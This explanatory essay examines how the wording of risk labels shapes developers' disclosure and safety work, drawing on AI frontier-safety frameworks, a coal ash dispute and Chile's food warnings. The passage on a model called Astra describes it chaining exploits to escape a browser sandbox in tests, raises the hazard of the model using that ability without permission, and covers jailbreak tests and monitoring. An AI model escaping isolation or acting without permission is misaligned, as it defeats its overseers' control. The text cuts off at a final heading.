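# How the wording of risk labels changes developer disclosure and safety behavior

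## Risk labels and the ways a developer can respond

A risk label is a name that a regulator or a company gives to a product, a firm or a model to mark how dangerous it is. Food packages, chemical drums, waste shipments and banks have carried such labels for decades. Regulators and AI companies now also apply them to artificial intelligence, with terms like "high-risk", "systemic risk" and "Critical". The labels are useful mainly to people who cannot inspect the thing themselves, since a customer or an official can read the label instead of the test results behind it. But the developer usually holds those results, and under many rules it also chooses its own product's label, which is called self-classification.

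The wording of a risk label may change what a developer does. An alarming name could frighten a firm into making its product safer, or into keeping quiet about the danger. Policymakers can choose neutral words to give firms less reason to hide, or alarming words to give firms more reason to remove the danger. They can also treat the wording as secondary and concentrate on the legal duties that come with the label. The evidence is hard to interpret because a harsher name nearly always comes with heavier duties, and few studies vary one while holding the other fixed.

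### The word, the threshold and the duties

A label consists of a word, a threshold and attached duties. The threshold is the measured or judged level at which the label begins to apply. The duties are the tests, safeguards, filings or limits that the label triggers by law or company policy. The word can also cause stigma, which is the loss that results from what customers, investors, staff or the public infer from the label, apart from any legal duty.

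OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) clearly shows all three parts. Under this policy, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One of the words it uses for cybersecurity is "High", and a model crosses that threshold if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The duties are security controls around the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company.

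These parts can vary separately, even within one company. In self-improvement, "High" brings only the security controls, so the label carries lighter duties there than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into numbered tiers, and for biological and chemical weapons it gives nearly the same thresholds different names. Tier 2 is almost word for word the High threshold (a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat), and Tier 3 matches Critical just as closely. Both documents use the phrase "severe harm", but they set very different levels for it. In the 2025 policy it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; in the later one it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

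The two OpenAI documents have different readers, carry different legal weight and impose different duties, so nobody can isolate the effect of the label "Critical" as against "Tier 3" by comparing how the company behaves under each.

Thresholds can also leave room for judgment. OpenAI uses tests that approximate the danger, then considers expert attempts to break the model, outside consultation and the quality of the tests before reaching what it describes as a holistic judgment. A sharp numerical threshold would remove the discretion this gives a firm that classifies its own models, but it would also give the firm a visible limit to stay under.

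### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is what a model can do, and a hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given who has access to the model and what could prevent the harm. Labels often don't clearly distinguish the three.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the company's model Astra attacked a hardened web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them together to escape the browser's protective isolation and run commands on the host computer. The hazard is that an attacker could use this capability, or that the model could use it without permission, and OpenAI planned for both. The size of the risk depends on the safeguards. In a set of tests that try to trick a model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI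 also added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level of capability and, in the same announcement, that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later, still with the Critical label.

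These two conclusions, both OpenAI's own, don't contradict each other. But an outsider could more easily check whether an exploit runs than check an estimate of how many attacks will get past the safeguards over the following year.

"Critical" is therefore a capability label, which describes what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue for categories based on expected harm instead, each with safeguards and responses fixed in advance. In their illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. To assign a model to a category, an assessor needs to know about the model, the likely attackers and the setting in which people will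 use it. Caputo and colleagues concede that capability tests are simpler to run and avoid much of the uncertainty in estimating harm, and that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to quantify.

Whether a label describes capability or risk changes what a developer gains from safety work. Safeguards lower a model's risk without changing its capability, so a developer that adds them under a capability label keeps the same alarming name. Under the Oxford proposal, some safeguards can move a system into a lower tier with a milder name.

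### The names that regulators and AI companies use

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, labels AI systems "high-risk" if they are used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or for safety functions in products that EU law already regulates. It applies the label "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with what it calls high-impact capabilities, which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage in a single incident. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from OpenAI's definition, which merges the Californian and European terms under "systemic", the milder of the two.

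OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. These definitions may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the policy, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

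Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered standards of protection that become stricter as models become more capable. According to an October 2024 entry on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), the company must upgrade to the ASL-3 standard for security or deployment once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. An April 2026 update added a lower tier with a milder name, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe.

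The labels' names are a poor guide to what they measure. The main numerical test for "systemic risk" is the amount of computation used in training. "Critical" sounds like an emergency but describes an ability. Anthropic's levels have "safety" in their name, but a higher level means more danger. Google's procedure at least separates ability from remaining risk. Google assesses what a model could do without safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains once they are in place.

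### Report, hide, reclassify or reduce

A developer that suspects its model has crossed a threshold can report this by applying the label and telling whomever the rules require. It does not need to be certain. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, and that it was pausing whatever internal work on the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In precautionary classification, which goes a step further, the developer applies the higher label because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports having treated models this way without direct evidence of a crossing. Regulators can make reporting less risky with a safe harbor, a promise not to use a good-faith report, or not to use it fully,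 against the developer that made it.

The developer can instead hide risk, either by withholding a bad result or by not running a test that might produce one. Not testing counts as hiding because it leaves outsiders just as uninformed, and a weak test can have the same effect. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that the results were large understatements, and nothing suggests that it meant to understate anything. But a model can score below a risk threshold because the test failed to draw out its full ability. OpenAI accordingly treats a one-time test of this kind as a lower bound on what its models can do.

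A developer can also reclassify its system. This can be honest, since first assessments can be wrong. Reclassification gaming means getting a milder label by changing the description, the test or a minor feature while the danger stays about the same. Self-classification makes gaming easier because the firm that benefits from the milder label also interprets the rule. Google, for instance, decides whether a new version of a model needs a fresh full assessment by judging whether its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless testing, but a less careful company could skew the judgment to avoid an assessment it needs.

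When the threshold is a number, gaming leaves a statistical trace called bunching, an unusual number of products or firms just on the unlabeled side of the line. If many developers stopped training slightly short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the bunching would not show whether each had built a weaker model or found a way to get the same dangerous abilities from less computation.

The last response is to reduce the danger. A developer can restrict access, add safeguards, or remove the capability, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. Of these, only removing the capability also removes a capability label. A firm can also combine responses. OpenAI reported Astra's abilities and worked to reduce the risk from them. Another firm might remove a dangerous ability and never mention that it had existed.

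### Why silence should fail, and often doesn't

Hiding information benefits a firm only if outsiders do not assume the worst about firms that stay silent. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions outsiders will assume the worst, so every firm discloses. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose ten developers have one model each, with a different danger score for each model, from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost but cannot fake it. Each loses business in proportion to the score that customers believe it has. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with scores from 1 to 5 prove theirs because they are better off doing so. Customers now assume an average of 8 for anyone still silent, so the developers with 6 and 7 disclose too. The average among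 the silent rises to 9, which leads the developer with 8 to disclose, and then to 9.5, which leads the one with 9 to disclose. Only the developer with the worst model stays silent, and customers can tell that its score is 10, even though no law forced anyone to disclose.

This process depends largely on customers noticing when a developer publishes no score and considering why. Suppose half of them don't, and assume a score of 5.5 for any model without a published one. Disclosure then stops early. Once the developers with scores of 1 to 7 have disclosed, attentive customers estimate the remaining models at 9 and inattentive customers at 5.5, for an average of 7.25. A developer with an 8 therefore does better by not disclosing. The scores of the three most dangerous models, which outsiders would most want to know, stay unpublished.

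Unravelling also fails when the firm may not know its own score. Suppose there are ten more developers with the same spread of danger, none of which has run any tests. They have nothing to disclose, and customers cannot tell them from developers that are hiding results. The tested developers with scores of 7 to 10 can then stay silent too, because customers estimate that the average silent model scores only about 6.4. Ignorance is a plausible excuse for AI developers, though it would not be for a drink maker asked about sugar content. In early August 2026 OpenAI could not determine whether Astra was at the Critical level. On September 1, after more evidence and further tests, it announced that Astra was. A law that punishes only the concealment of known results makes the problem worse by giving firms a reason not to test.

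Grossman and Milgrom's argument also assumes that disclosure harms a firm only by revealing bad news. That assumption usually fails for risk labels, because a firm that reports takes on the duties attached to the label.

### A worked example of wording and cost

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer cares only about cost and has a model that has crossed a threshold. Reporting this brings duties that cost 10 and stigma that costs 4 if the label uses a harsh word or 1 if it uses a neutral one, for a total of 14 or 11. Hiding it brings a penalty of 50 if the developer is caught and nothing otherwise, so hiding costs 50*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of being caught.

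Reporting costs the developer 11 under the neutral word and 14 under the harsh one. At *q* = 0.20, hiding costs 10, so the developer hides under either word. At *q* = 0.30, hiding costs 15, so the developer reports under either word. At *q* = 0.25, hiding costs 12.5, so the developer reports under the neutral word but hides under the harsh one.

More generally, the developer reports when 50*q* is greater than 10 plus the stigma, so the tipping point is *q* = 0.22 for the neutral word and 0.28 for the harsh one. The choice of word changes the decision only when *q* is between these two values, where the firm is already close to indifferent between hiding and reporting. The width of this band is the difference in stigma divided by the penalty, 3/50, so doubling the penalty would halve it.

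Suppose the developer can also remove the danger entirely, at a cost of 12. No label would then apply, and the developer would have no danger left to hide.

| Chance of being caught | Cost of hiding | Neutral word (reporting costs 11) | Harsh word (reporting costs 14) | Harsh word, if removal is possible at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | hides | hides | hides |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | reports | hides | removes the danger |
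| 0.30 | 15 | reports | reports | removes the danger |

The neutral column stays the same when removal becomes possible, because the developer still loses less by reporting (11) than by removing the danger (12). Under the harsh word, the developer now removes the danger whenever *q* is above 0.24. At 0.30, for example, it removes the danger under the harsh word but reports it under the neutral one. The developer never reports under the harsh word, since it always loses less by removing the danger, so harsher wording can lead to more safety work but less disclosure.

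It is not obvious whether a regulator should prefer removal or a report. Removal gets rid of one dangerous model, but the regulator may learn nothing about an ability that competitors' models could also have. A report gives the regulator that knowledge but leaves the ability in place, under whatever protection the duties provide. If the duties are good, the two outcomes may be about equally safe. The harsh word can also reduce reporting without improving safety. For values of *q* between 0.22 and 0.24, the developer reports under the neutral word but hides the ability under the harsh one, because it would lose more by reporting or removal than by hiding.

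The example also makes wording look more influential by leaving out reclassification. Suppose the developer could redescribe its model, at a cost of 5 and with no risk of a challenge, to get a milder label that carries no duties. It would do so under either word in every row of the table.

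## The case for neutral wording

In the worked example, the harsh word cost the developer 4 on top of duties that cost 10. People who favor neutral names think a frightening name often costs a firm more than all its legal duties. Their argument has five steps.

1. Customers, lenders and investors seldom read the rule behind a label. They react to the name, and may apply it to related products that the rule leaves alone.
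2. A firm can budget for its duties and knows when it has met them. It can do neither with the loss from a frightening name, which may continue however well the firm complies.
3. Firms have some control over whether they receive the label. They can skip the test, keep the result to themselves or fight the classification, and it is worth their while to spend up to the full cost of the label, stigma included, on doing so.
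4. Until the label applies, the duties protect nobody. Avoidance therefore costs the public protection as well as information.
5. The regulator could attach the same duties to a duller name, which would leave firms with less to avoid and the public no worse protected.

If the harsh word in the example caused a stigma loss of 20 instead of 4, the total loss from reporting would be 30, including 10 for duties, and the developer would report only if the chance of detection exceeded 60%. Under the neutral word, with a stigma loss of 1, it would still report above 22%. Banks that avoid central-bank loans for fear of looking weak seem to reason this way, and Anthropic has described perverse incentives in its own labeling policy. A safe harbor would not remove the stigma loss, because it binds the regulator but not the firm's customers.

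The argument assumes that outsiders react to the word itself, not to facts about the danger that they would learn anyway. It also assumes that the new name stays neutral once people find out what it refers to, and that the duties still apply after the name changes. Finally, it assumes that the firm has no cheap way to remove the danger. If the firm does have one, the alarming name may lead it to make the model safer, as in the example.

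Coal ash meets that last condition, since a power company cannot burn coal without making ash, which contains arsenic and other toxic metals. It was also the subject of a six-year dispute in the United States over the word "hazardous".

### The dispute over coal ash

Congress exempted coal ash from the federal hazardous-waste rules in 1980 while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied it, and in 2000 EPA decided to let the states regulate its disposal. On December 22, 2008, a storage pond wall collapsed at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee. More than a billion gallons of wet ash spread over 300 acres and damaged 40 homes. In its cost-benefit analysis of new ash rules, EPA (2010) estimated that the cleanup would cost $933 million to $1.2 billion.

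EPA could issue such rules under either of two parts of the federal waste law. Subtitle C covers hazardous waste and provides for enforceable permits. Subtitle D covers other solid waste, including household garbage, and gives the federal government much weaker powers. EPA's October 2009 draft used Subtitle C, according to *Comments from the Center for Progressive Reform* (Steinzor and Patoka, 2010). The Center wanted the stricter rule. The White House office that reviews regulations then held 47 meetings about the draft, two-thirds of them with industry representatives who opposed it. In June, EPA (2010) published a proposal that set out both options and asked for comments.

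Neither route would have regulated ash that companies reused. At the time they reused about 45% of their ash, for example to replace some of the cement in concrete or as gypsum in wallboard. Recyclers, power companies and state officials argued that calling the rest "hazardous" would still ruin this trade, because the reused and discarded ash were the same material. They said customers would be frightened or fear lawsuits, and competitors selling newly mined materials would encourage those fears. Some said the damage had already started. One commenter reported requests to stop selling boiler slag, a glassy kind of ash, for use on icy roads. In December 2009 the heads of the committee behind a major concrete standard wrote that they would remove fly ash, the powdery kind, from the standard if EPA declared discarded ash hazardous.

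Part of the feared loss was due to law rather than stigma, because many states barred hazardous waste from their reuse programs. EPA looked at the ten states that used the most fly ash and concluded that these bans would not necessarily apply to reused ash, though Florida's probably would.

EPA doubted that the hazardous label would do much harm. It expected higher disposal costs to push more ash into reuse, and it pointed to wastes that were recycled despite already carrying the label. Recyclers took 42% to 51% of the dust from electric steel furnaces between 2001 and 2007, and some of it went into fertilizer. They took about 35% of electroplating sludge in 2007. These figures show that recycling can continue under the label, but not how much would have been recycled without it. EPA also admitted that many of the resulting products were not for use in homes, so they are weak evidence of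 how people would feel about wallboard.

EPA nevertheless offered a milder name. Under the hazardous route, it would list ash as a "special waste" in a new section of the regulations, separate from the list of hazardous wastes. The hazardous-waste requirements would still apply, with some adjustments for ash. This came close to the pure form of the neutral-name proposal, since the name would change but the duties would stay nearly the same. However, ash for disposal would still have counted as a "hazardous substance" under the federal cleanup law and as a "hazardous material" in transport.

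### How EPA modeled stigma

EPA started from a forecast that, without new rules, companies would reuse 88% of coal ash by 2061. To model stigma, it assumed that government purchases of concrete and a few other products would continue as before, because buyers were under federal guidelines to buy recycled materials. It assumed that private purchases of those products would fall by 50%, along with most other uses that bind the ash into something solid, and that loose uses, such as road base and fill, would fall by 80%. Based on 2005 figures, these reductions came to 24.7 million of 48.5 million tons, or 51%.

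A 51% cut to the 2012 forecast meant a loss of about 35 million tons. EPA then kept the loss at 35 million tons in every year to 2061, so its model did not allow for buyers' fear fading over time.

EPA then estimated the value of the lost reuse. Power companies received only about $3 a ton for ash on average, and at market prices the loss came to $18.7 billion over 50 years. But EPA also counted wider benefits, mainly the pollution that manufacturers avoid when they make less cement, which raised the loss to $233.5 billion. It then added $20.3 billion for compliance and subtracted $2.7 billion to $17.7 billion for prevented cancers, groundwater cleanups and spills. The net cost was $236 billion to $251 billion.

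EPA ran the same calculation with reuse rising and with reuse unchanged. The table gives the results in billions of dollars over 50 years, with future amounts discounted at 7% a year.

| Assumption about reuse | Value of the change in reuse under the hazardous route | Net benefit, hazardous route ("special waste") | Net benefit, non-hazardous route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises because disposal costs more | +84.5 | +66.9 to +81.8 | +26.9 to +33.7 |
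| Does not change | 0 | −17.6 to −2.6 | −6.9 to −0.1 |
| Falls because of stigma | −233.5 | −251.2 to −236.2 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

EPA described its stigma percentages as worst-case assumptions and thought reuse would most likely rise, partly because the label would be "special waste" and not "hazardous waste". But its forecast of a rise was not much better founded than those percentages. EPA estimated that the stricter hazardous-waste rule would add about $26 a ton to the cost of disposal, or 28% of the $94.50 baseline cost of ash as a raw material (price, disposal and transport together). It then assumed that reuse would rise by the same 28%. Without that assumption, the rule cost more than the benefits EPA could price.

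The value of each reused ton was also uncertain. EPA (2015) estimated the environmental benefits of reuse at $2.3 billion a year, a tenth of its 2010 figure of $23 billion. So even if stigma had halved reuse, the loss might have been far below $233.5 billion.

### Why the final rule took the non-hazardous route

EPA agreed to finish its coal ash rule only after environmental groups sued, according to Legal Planet's *EPA Waters Down Final Rule for Coal Ash* (2014). By then it had received over 450,000 comments, most of them about whether to regulate the ash as hazardous or non-hazardous waste, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. On December 19, 2014, EPA chose non-hazardous. The rule requires operators to line new disposal sites, monitor groundwater, and close unlined ponds that pollute it.

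EPA's *Miscellaneous Frequent Questions about Implementing the Final Rule* lists the three factors that weighed most: the risks of mismanaged ash, the adequacy of state programs and the record of past damage. Stigma is not among them. EPA had confirmed 157 cases of proven or potential damage, but it did not know how new pollution controls at power plants would change the ash or how well states enforced their own rules. It therefore postponed the decision on whether ash needed hazardous-waste regulation and left the exemption in place.

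Legal Planet, a law blog, instead saw White House influence and judged the result weaker than even the 2010 non-hazardous option. Both accounts could be true. Anyone arguing privately against the stricter rule could have used an estimate of $233.5 billion in lost reuse, but EPA's published reasons don't show that the estimate determined the outcome.

The milder classification placed the rule under Subtitle D, which at the time did not let EPA issue permits, require states to issue them or enforce the standards itself. Companies had to apply the rule on their own, with certificates from engineers and public websites as a check. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2015), a speaker called this "a genuine dilemma": EPA could have both an enforceable permit program and the hazardous designation, or neither. The argument for a neutral name depends on a regulator being able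 to change the word and keep the duties, but in this case EPA gave up much of its power to enforce them.

### The critics' reply

Steinzor and Patoka objected that EPA had no evidence for cuts of 50% and 80%. EPA's earlier draft had discussed stigma without quantifying it. They also saw no reason for the fear to last 50 years, since buyers would have time to learn that the products were safe and that the feared lawsuits had not happened. Finally, they found EPA's assumptions about human behavior inconsistent. Its estimate of the value of preventing cancers assumed that people weigh risks calmly enough to pay 58.3% as much to avoid a nonfatal cancer as a fatal one, while its stigma estimate assumed that many of the same people would avoid a safe product because of a word.

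Steinzor and Patoka also objected on legal grounds. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not consider stigma when deciding whether to list recycled oil as hazardous. They thought the ruling should apply to coal ash, where the label would cover only the discarded material and the stigma would be less direct. But the provision on coal ash tells EPA to consider "current and potential utilization", so their reading is open to dispute.

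The critics' best evidence came from other wastes. EPA had asked for examples of a waste that companies recycled less after it was regulated. According to Slesinger's *Industry's Coal Ash Claims are Bogus*, a post written with the environmental law group Earthjustice, nobody could name one among the many wastes regulated since 1980. Slesinger worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which also wanted a stricter rule, but the industry had every reason to produce an example if it had one. Its failure to do so is evidence against the idea that the hazardous label routinely destroys recycling, though a smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

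The critics also used industry figures on reuse from the American Coal Ash Association's yearly survey. The totals below include ash that companies put into old mines, but the last column excludes it.

| Year | Ash produced (million tons) | Ash reused (million tons) | Share reused | Share without mine filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 108.5 | 32.0 | 29% | 23% |
| 2008 | 136.1 | 60.6 | 45% | 37% |
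| 2012 | 110 | 51.8 | 47% | 36% |

At the end of the dispute, National Geographic's *EPA Decides That Coal Ash, Which Pervades Our Homes, Is Non-Hazardous* put the share at about 45%.

Both sides could find support in these numbers. The association pointed out that reuse had grown quickly until 2008 and stalled in 2009, when EPA began considering new rules, and it blamed the uncertainty. Slesinger compared the use of fly ash in concrete with cement production and construction spending, and found that all three fell in the recession. If stigma had been driving buyers away, cement should have gained at the expense of ash.

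The tonnage of reused ash fell by about 15% between 2008 and 2012, but power plants also produced 19% less ash, so the share of ash that was reused held steady. EPA had forecast that, without any new rule, the share would be 51% in 2012. The actual share was 47%, and the gap of about four percentage points includes any effect of stigma, the recession and everything else. In EPA's stigma scenario, the share that year would have been about 25%.

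### What the dispute can prove

EPA never applied the label, so comparing the figures with the 25% scenario does not test that scenario fairly. The figures show how buyers behaved when they knew the label might come. The recyclers can reasonably say that an actual listing would have frightened more buyers. The critics can reply that buyers heard about the danger for years and mostly kept buying. This evidence favors the critics on the size of the effect, but it cannot rule out a loss that only a real listing would have caused.

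Reuse figures from after 2014 could not settle the question either. The final rule made the hazardous label less likely and disposal more expensive at the same time, so both sides would have predicted a rise in reuse. The threat of the label also did not disappear entirely. Power Magazine reported an industry complaint that EPA had left open the possibility of a hazardous listing later.

The dispute bears on only one of the three kinds of avoidance in the wider argument about neutral names. Power companies fought the classification, but they could hardly conceal that they produced ash, so the case provides little evidence on whether a frightening name stops firms from testing or reporting. Even their opposition is hard to attribute to the word. EPA estimated that compliance would cost about $12 billion more under the hazardous classification than under the non-hazardous one, which would have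 been enough reason to oppose it whatever it was called.

The offer of "special waste" is more informative, because it changed the name but kept most of the duties. By Slesinger's account, power companies and the ash association still argued that even "special waste" would carry a stigma. They may have been using stigma as a respectable argument against expensive duties, in which case the word was not the main problem. Or they may have sincerely expected customers to see through a new name for waste that the law still handled as hazardous, in which case a milder word would not have removed the stigma.

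## The case for alarming wording

If a firm can remove a danger at a reasonable cost, an alarming label may lead it to do so when a neutral one would not, as in the worked example. This condition holds for a cereal company, which can take sugar out of its cereal, but it did not hold for power companies, which could not burn coal without making ash.

People who favor alarming names think labels work through stigma. A firm often earns nothing by making a product safer, because customers cannot tell it from the others. If a label drives customers away, a firm that gets its product under the label's threshold keeps sales it would otherwise have lost, and those sales pay for the safety work. If the name is so mild that customers ignore it, avoiding the label brings in no extra revenue to pay for that work.

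The regulator doesn't need to know how to make the product safer or what that would cost. Each firm can work this out for itself, and the firms that can improve their products most cheaply have the most reason to do so. These improvements also protect customers who never look at labels, since they buy the same product as everyone else.

The case for alarming wording depends on customers avoiding labeled products, and on firms responding by making safer products instead of describing existing ones differently. Chile's food warnings provide unusually good evidence on both points.

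### Chile's "high in" warnings

In June 2016 Chile began to require "high in" warnings, such as "high in sugar", on the front of packaged foods that exceeded set levels of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. For solid foods, the first thresholds were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Companies may not sell products with these warnings in schools or advertise them to children under 14.

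Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals and the purchases of 524,000 regular shoppers at Walmart's Chilean stores between 2015 and 2018. After Chile's labeling law took effect, sales of labeled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabeled ones. To find out whether the drop depended on what shoppers already believed, the economists surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. Respondents' guesses about calories had a correlation of only 0.26 with the actual figures.

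The economists then divided the labeled cereals into two groups by these guesses. Sales of the cereals that people had thought were lower in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabeled cereals and stayed down. Sales of those that people already thought were high in calories dipped, then recovered within about six months. The 40% overstates the labeled cereals' own losses, because some of their buyers switched to the unlabeled cereals in the comparison.

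This result helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of the restrictions that came with it. The school and advertising bans applied to every labeled cereal, so they do not easily explain why only one group suffered a lasting loss. The result is weaker evidence for alarming wording, because both groups carried the same kind of warning, and if the phrase itself had frightened shoppers, it should have hurt both. The lasting loss came where the label told shoppers something they didn't know. Chile did not try a milder phrase, so a duller label with the same information might have worked as well.

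Cereal makers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie threshold in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them only just. Of the 27 regulated cereals above the sugar threshold, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams per 100 grams. Weighted by sales before the law, average sugar content fell by 11.5%, from 21.54 to 19.06 grams per 100 grams, and average calories fell by 2.8%, from 383.6 to 372.8 kilocalories.

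### How much the new recipes were worth

Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the effect of shoppers' choices from the effect of new recipes. Shoppers in the model care about taste, price and health, but have to guess how healthy each cereal is. Firms choose prices and recipes to maximize profit. The economists compared a market without the law to three versions of a market with it.

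In the first version, cereals get labels but firms change nothing. Each shopper gains the equivalent of $0.27 a year by choosing cereals that are healthier and cheaper, though less tasty. In the second, firms can change their prices, and the gain falls to $0.25, partly because unlabeled cereals become more expensive. In the third, firms can change their recipes too, and the gain rises to $0.46, 70% more than in the first version. Reformulating raises the cost of making a cereal by about 4.4% of the average cereal price, but the health benefit outweighs this.

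These gains are small, at 1.8% of what people spend on cereal and 8% of what they would gain if they knew the exact contents of every box. The model assumes that the new recipes taste the same, and it leaves out any worry or displeasure that a warning causes. That omission matters little for a phrase like "high in calories", but would matter more for a label meant to frighten people.

The same model suggests that a regulator should set a stricter threshold if it expects firms to change their recipes. If recipes were fixed, the label could help only by informing shoppers, and the best threshold for sugar would be the most informative one, 16.5 grams per 100 grams. When firms can change their recipes, the threshold also gives them a target, and the best value falls to 8.5 grams. Consumers then gain 20% more than they would at 16.5 grams.

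A stricter threshold helps only if firms are still willing to meet it. Suppose two cereals contain 12 and 16 grams of sugar, and each maker would remove up to 8 grams to avoid a label. With a threshold of 16.5 grams, neither cereal needs to change. At 8.5 grams, both makers reformulate and remove 11 grams between them. At 3 grams, each would have to remove more than 8 grams, so both accept the label and remove nothing.

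### Why yogurt changed and cookies didn't

*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the cereal study to everything that Walmart's regular customers in Chile bought to eat or drink. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%. The declines lasted through the remaining two years or so of data. Both shoppers' choices and new recipes contributed. Because Chile's labeling law applied to the whole country at once, the study had no unlabeled group for comparison, and other changes in those years could also have contributed.

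Shoppers switched to unlabeled products of the same kind but hardly moved between kinds of food, such as from cereal to fruit. This switching was much smaller for soft drinks (about 10%) than for cereal (26%). People already knew which soft drinks were sugary, with a correlation of 0.94 between guessed and actual sugar.

Firms' responses varied even more. Among products that had been over the sugar threshold, they brought nearly all the yogurt below it but less than 10% of the cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener and keep the taste. In cookies, sugar also provides bulk, and without it they may crumble. Coca-Cola changed regular Fanta and Sprite, but makers of some other sugary soft drinks left them as they were, probably because they already sold a sugar-free version. Although the label and its duties were the same for every product, how much firms reformulated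 depended largely on how hard it was to remove the sugar.

### Is bunching gaming or success?

Bunching alone doesn't show how much the products changed. A cereal that went from 23 grams of sugar to 22 ends up with the same amount as one that went from 31 to 22, so telling them apart requires knowing how much sugar each started with.

Most of the recipe changes in Chile were substantive. Cereals that ended up just under the sugar threshold had lost an average of 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams, roughly a quarter of their sugar. Calorie cuts were smaller, at about 25 kilocalories, or 7%. Firms generally did not offset these cuts by adding more of another regulated nutrient. The 2025 study by Barahona and colleagues found that new recipes usually improved several nutrients at once.

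Chile also tightened its thresholds in 2018 and 2019. By 2021 many products, mainly drinks and yogurts, had bunched again at the stricter levels, which means their makers had removed more sugar. Most of the bunching on sugar was therefore real improvement rather than gaming through reclassification.

But firms had little reason to go further than the threshold required. Bunching also made the absence of a label less informative, because more of the unlabeled cereals now had almost enough sugar to need one. In the cereal model, this canceled out the benefit to shoppers of less sugary recipes, and the gain from reformulation came from calories. The label also did little about products far above the threshold. More broadly, *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* (Reyes, Taillie and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of products over at least one threshold fell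 only from 51% to 44% after the first stage.

### The sweeteners that escaped the label

Manufacturers can reduce a labeled danger in a product while increasing an unlabeled one. Chile's law set no threshold for non-nutritive (low- or no-calorie) sweeteners such as sucralose and stevia. *Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners* (Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues, 2021) compared the ingredients of 999 products before the law and about seven months after it began. The share with at least one of these sweeteners rose from 37.9% to 43.6%. Of the products that had dropped below the sugar threshold, 34.4% newly contained one, compared with 2.8% of the others.

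An earlier study found no increase in the use of sweeteners in breakfast cereals. However, Barahona and colleagues used later data to check the ingredients of 17 reformulated cereals, and found that 29% had started using sucralose, 35% stevia and 47% maltitol (with some overlap). The earlier study did not count maltitol. Cereal makers seem to have made the same substitution, only later or with a different ingredient.

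In drinks, substitutes replaced almost all of the sweetness lost from sugar. *Did the sweetness of beverages change* (Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues, 2022) compared the purchases of more than 2,000 Chilean households with what earlier trends would have predicted. Sweetness from sugar was 14.5% lower, sweetness from substitutes was 35.4% higher, and total sweetness did not change. Parents who wanted to avoid both sugar and substitutes had few options. *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* found these sweeteners in over 98% of the juice powders and flavored milks in a later sample of Chilean products.

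Whether this was gaming depends on how harmful the sweeteners are, which is uncertain. Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues point out that their long-term safety is not established, especially for children, and that we lack good evidence that they help with weight control. Replacing a known danger with a possible one may still be an improvement. But a label gives manufacturers a reason to remove only what it covers, so the regulator has to watch what replaces it. Mexico's 2020 rules, for example, require a notice on products that contain sweeteners.

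### Too many warnings in California

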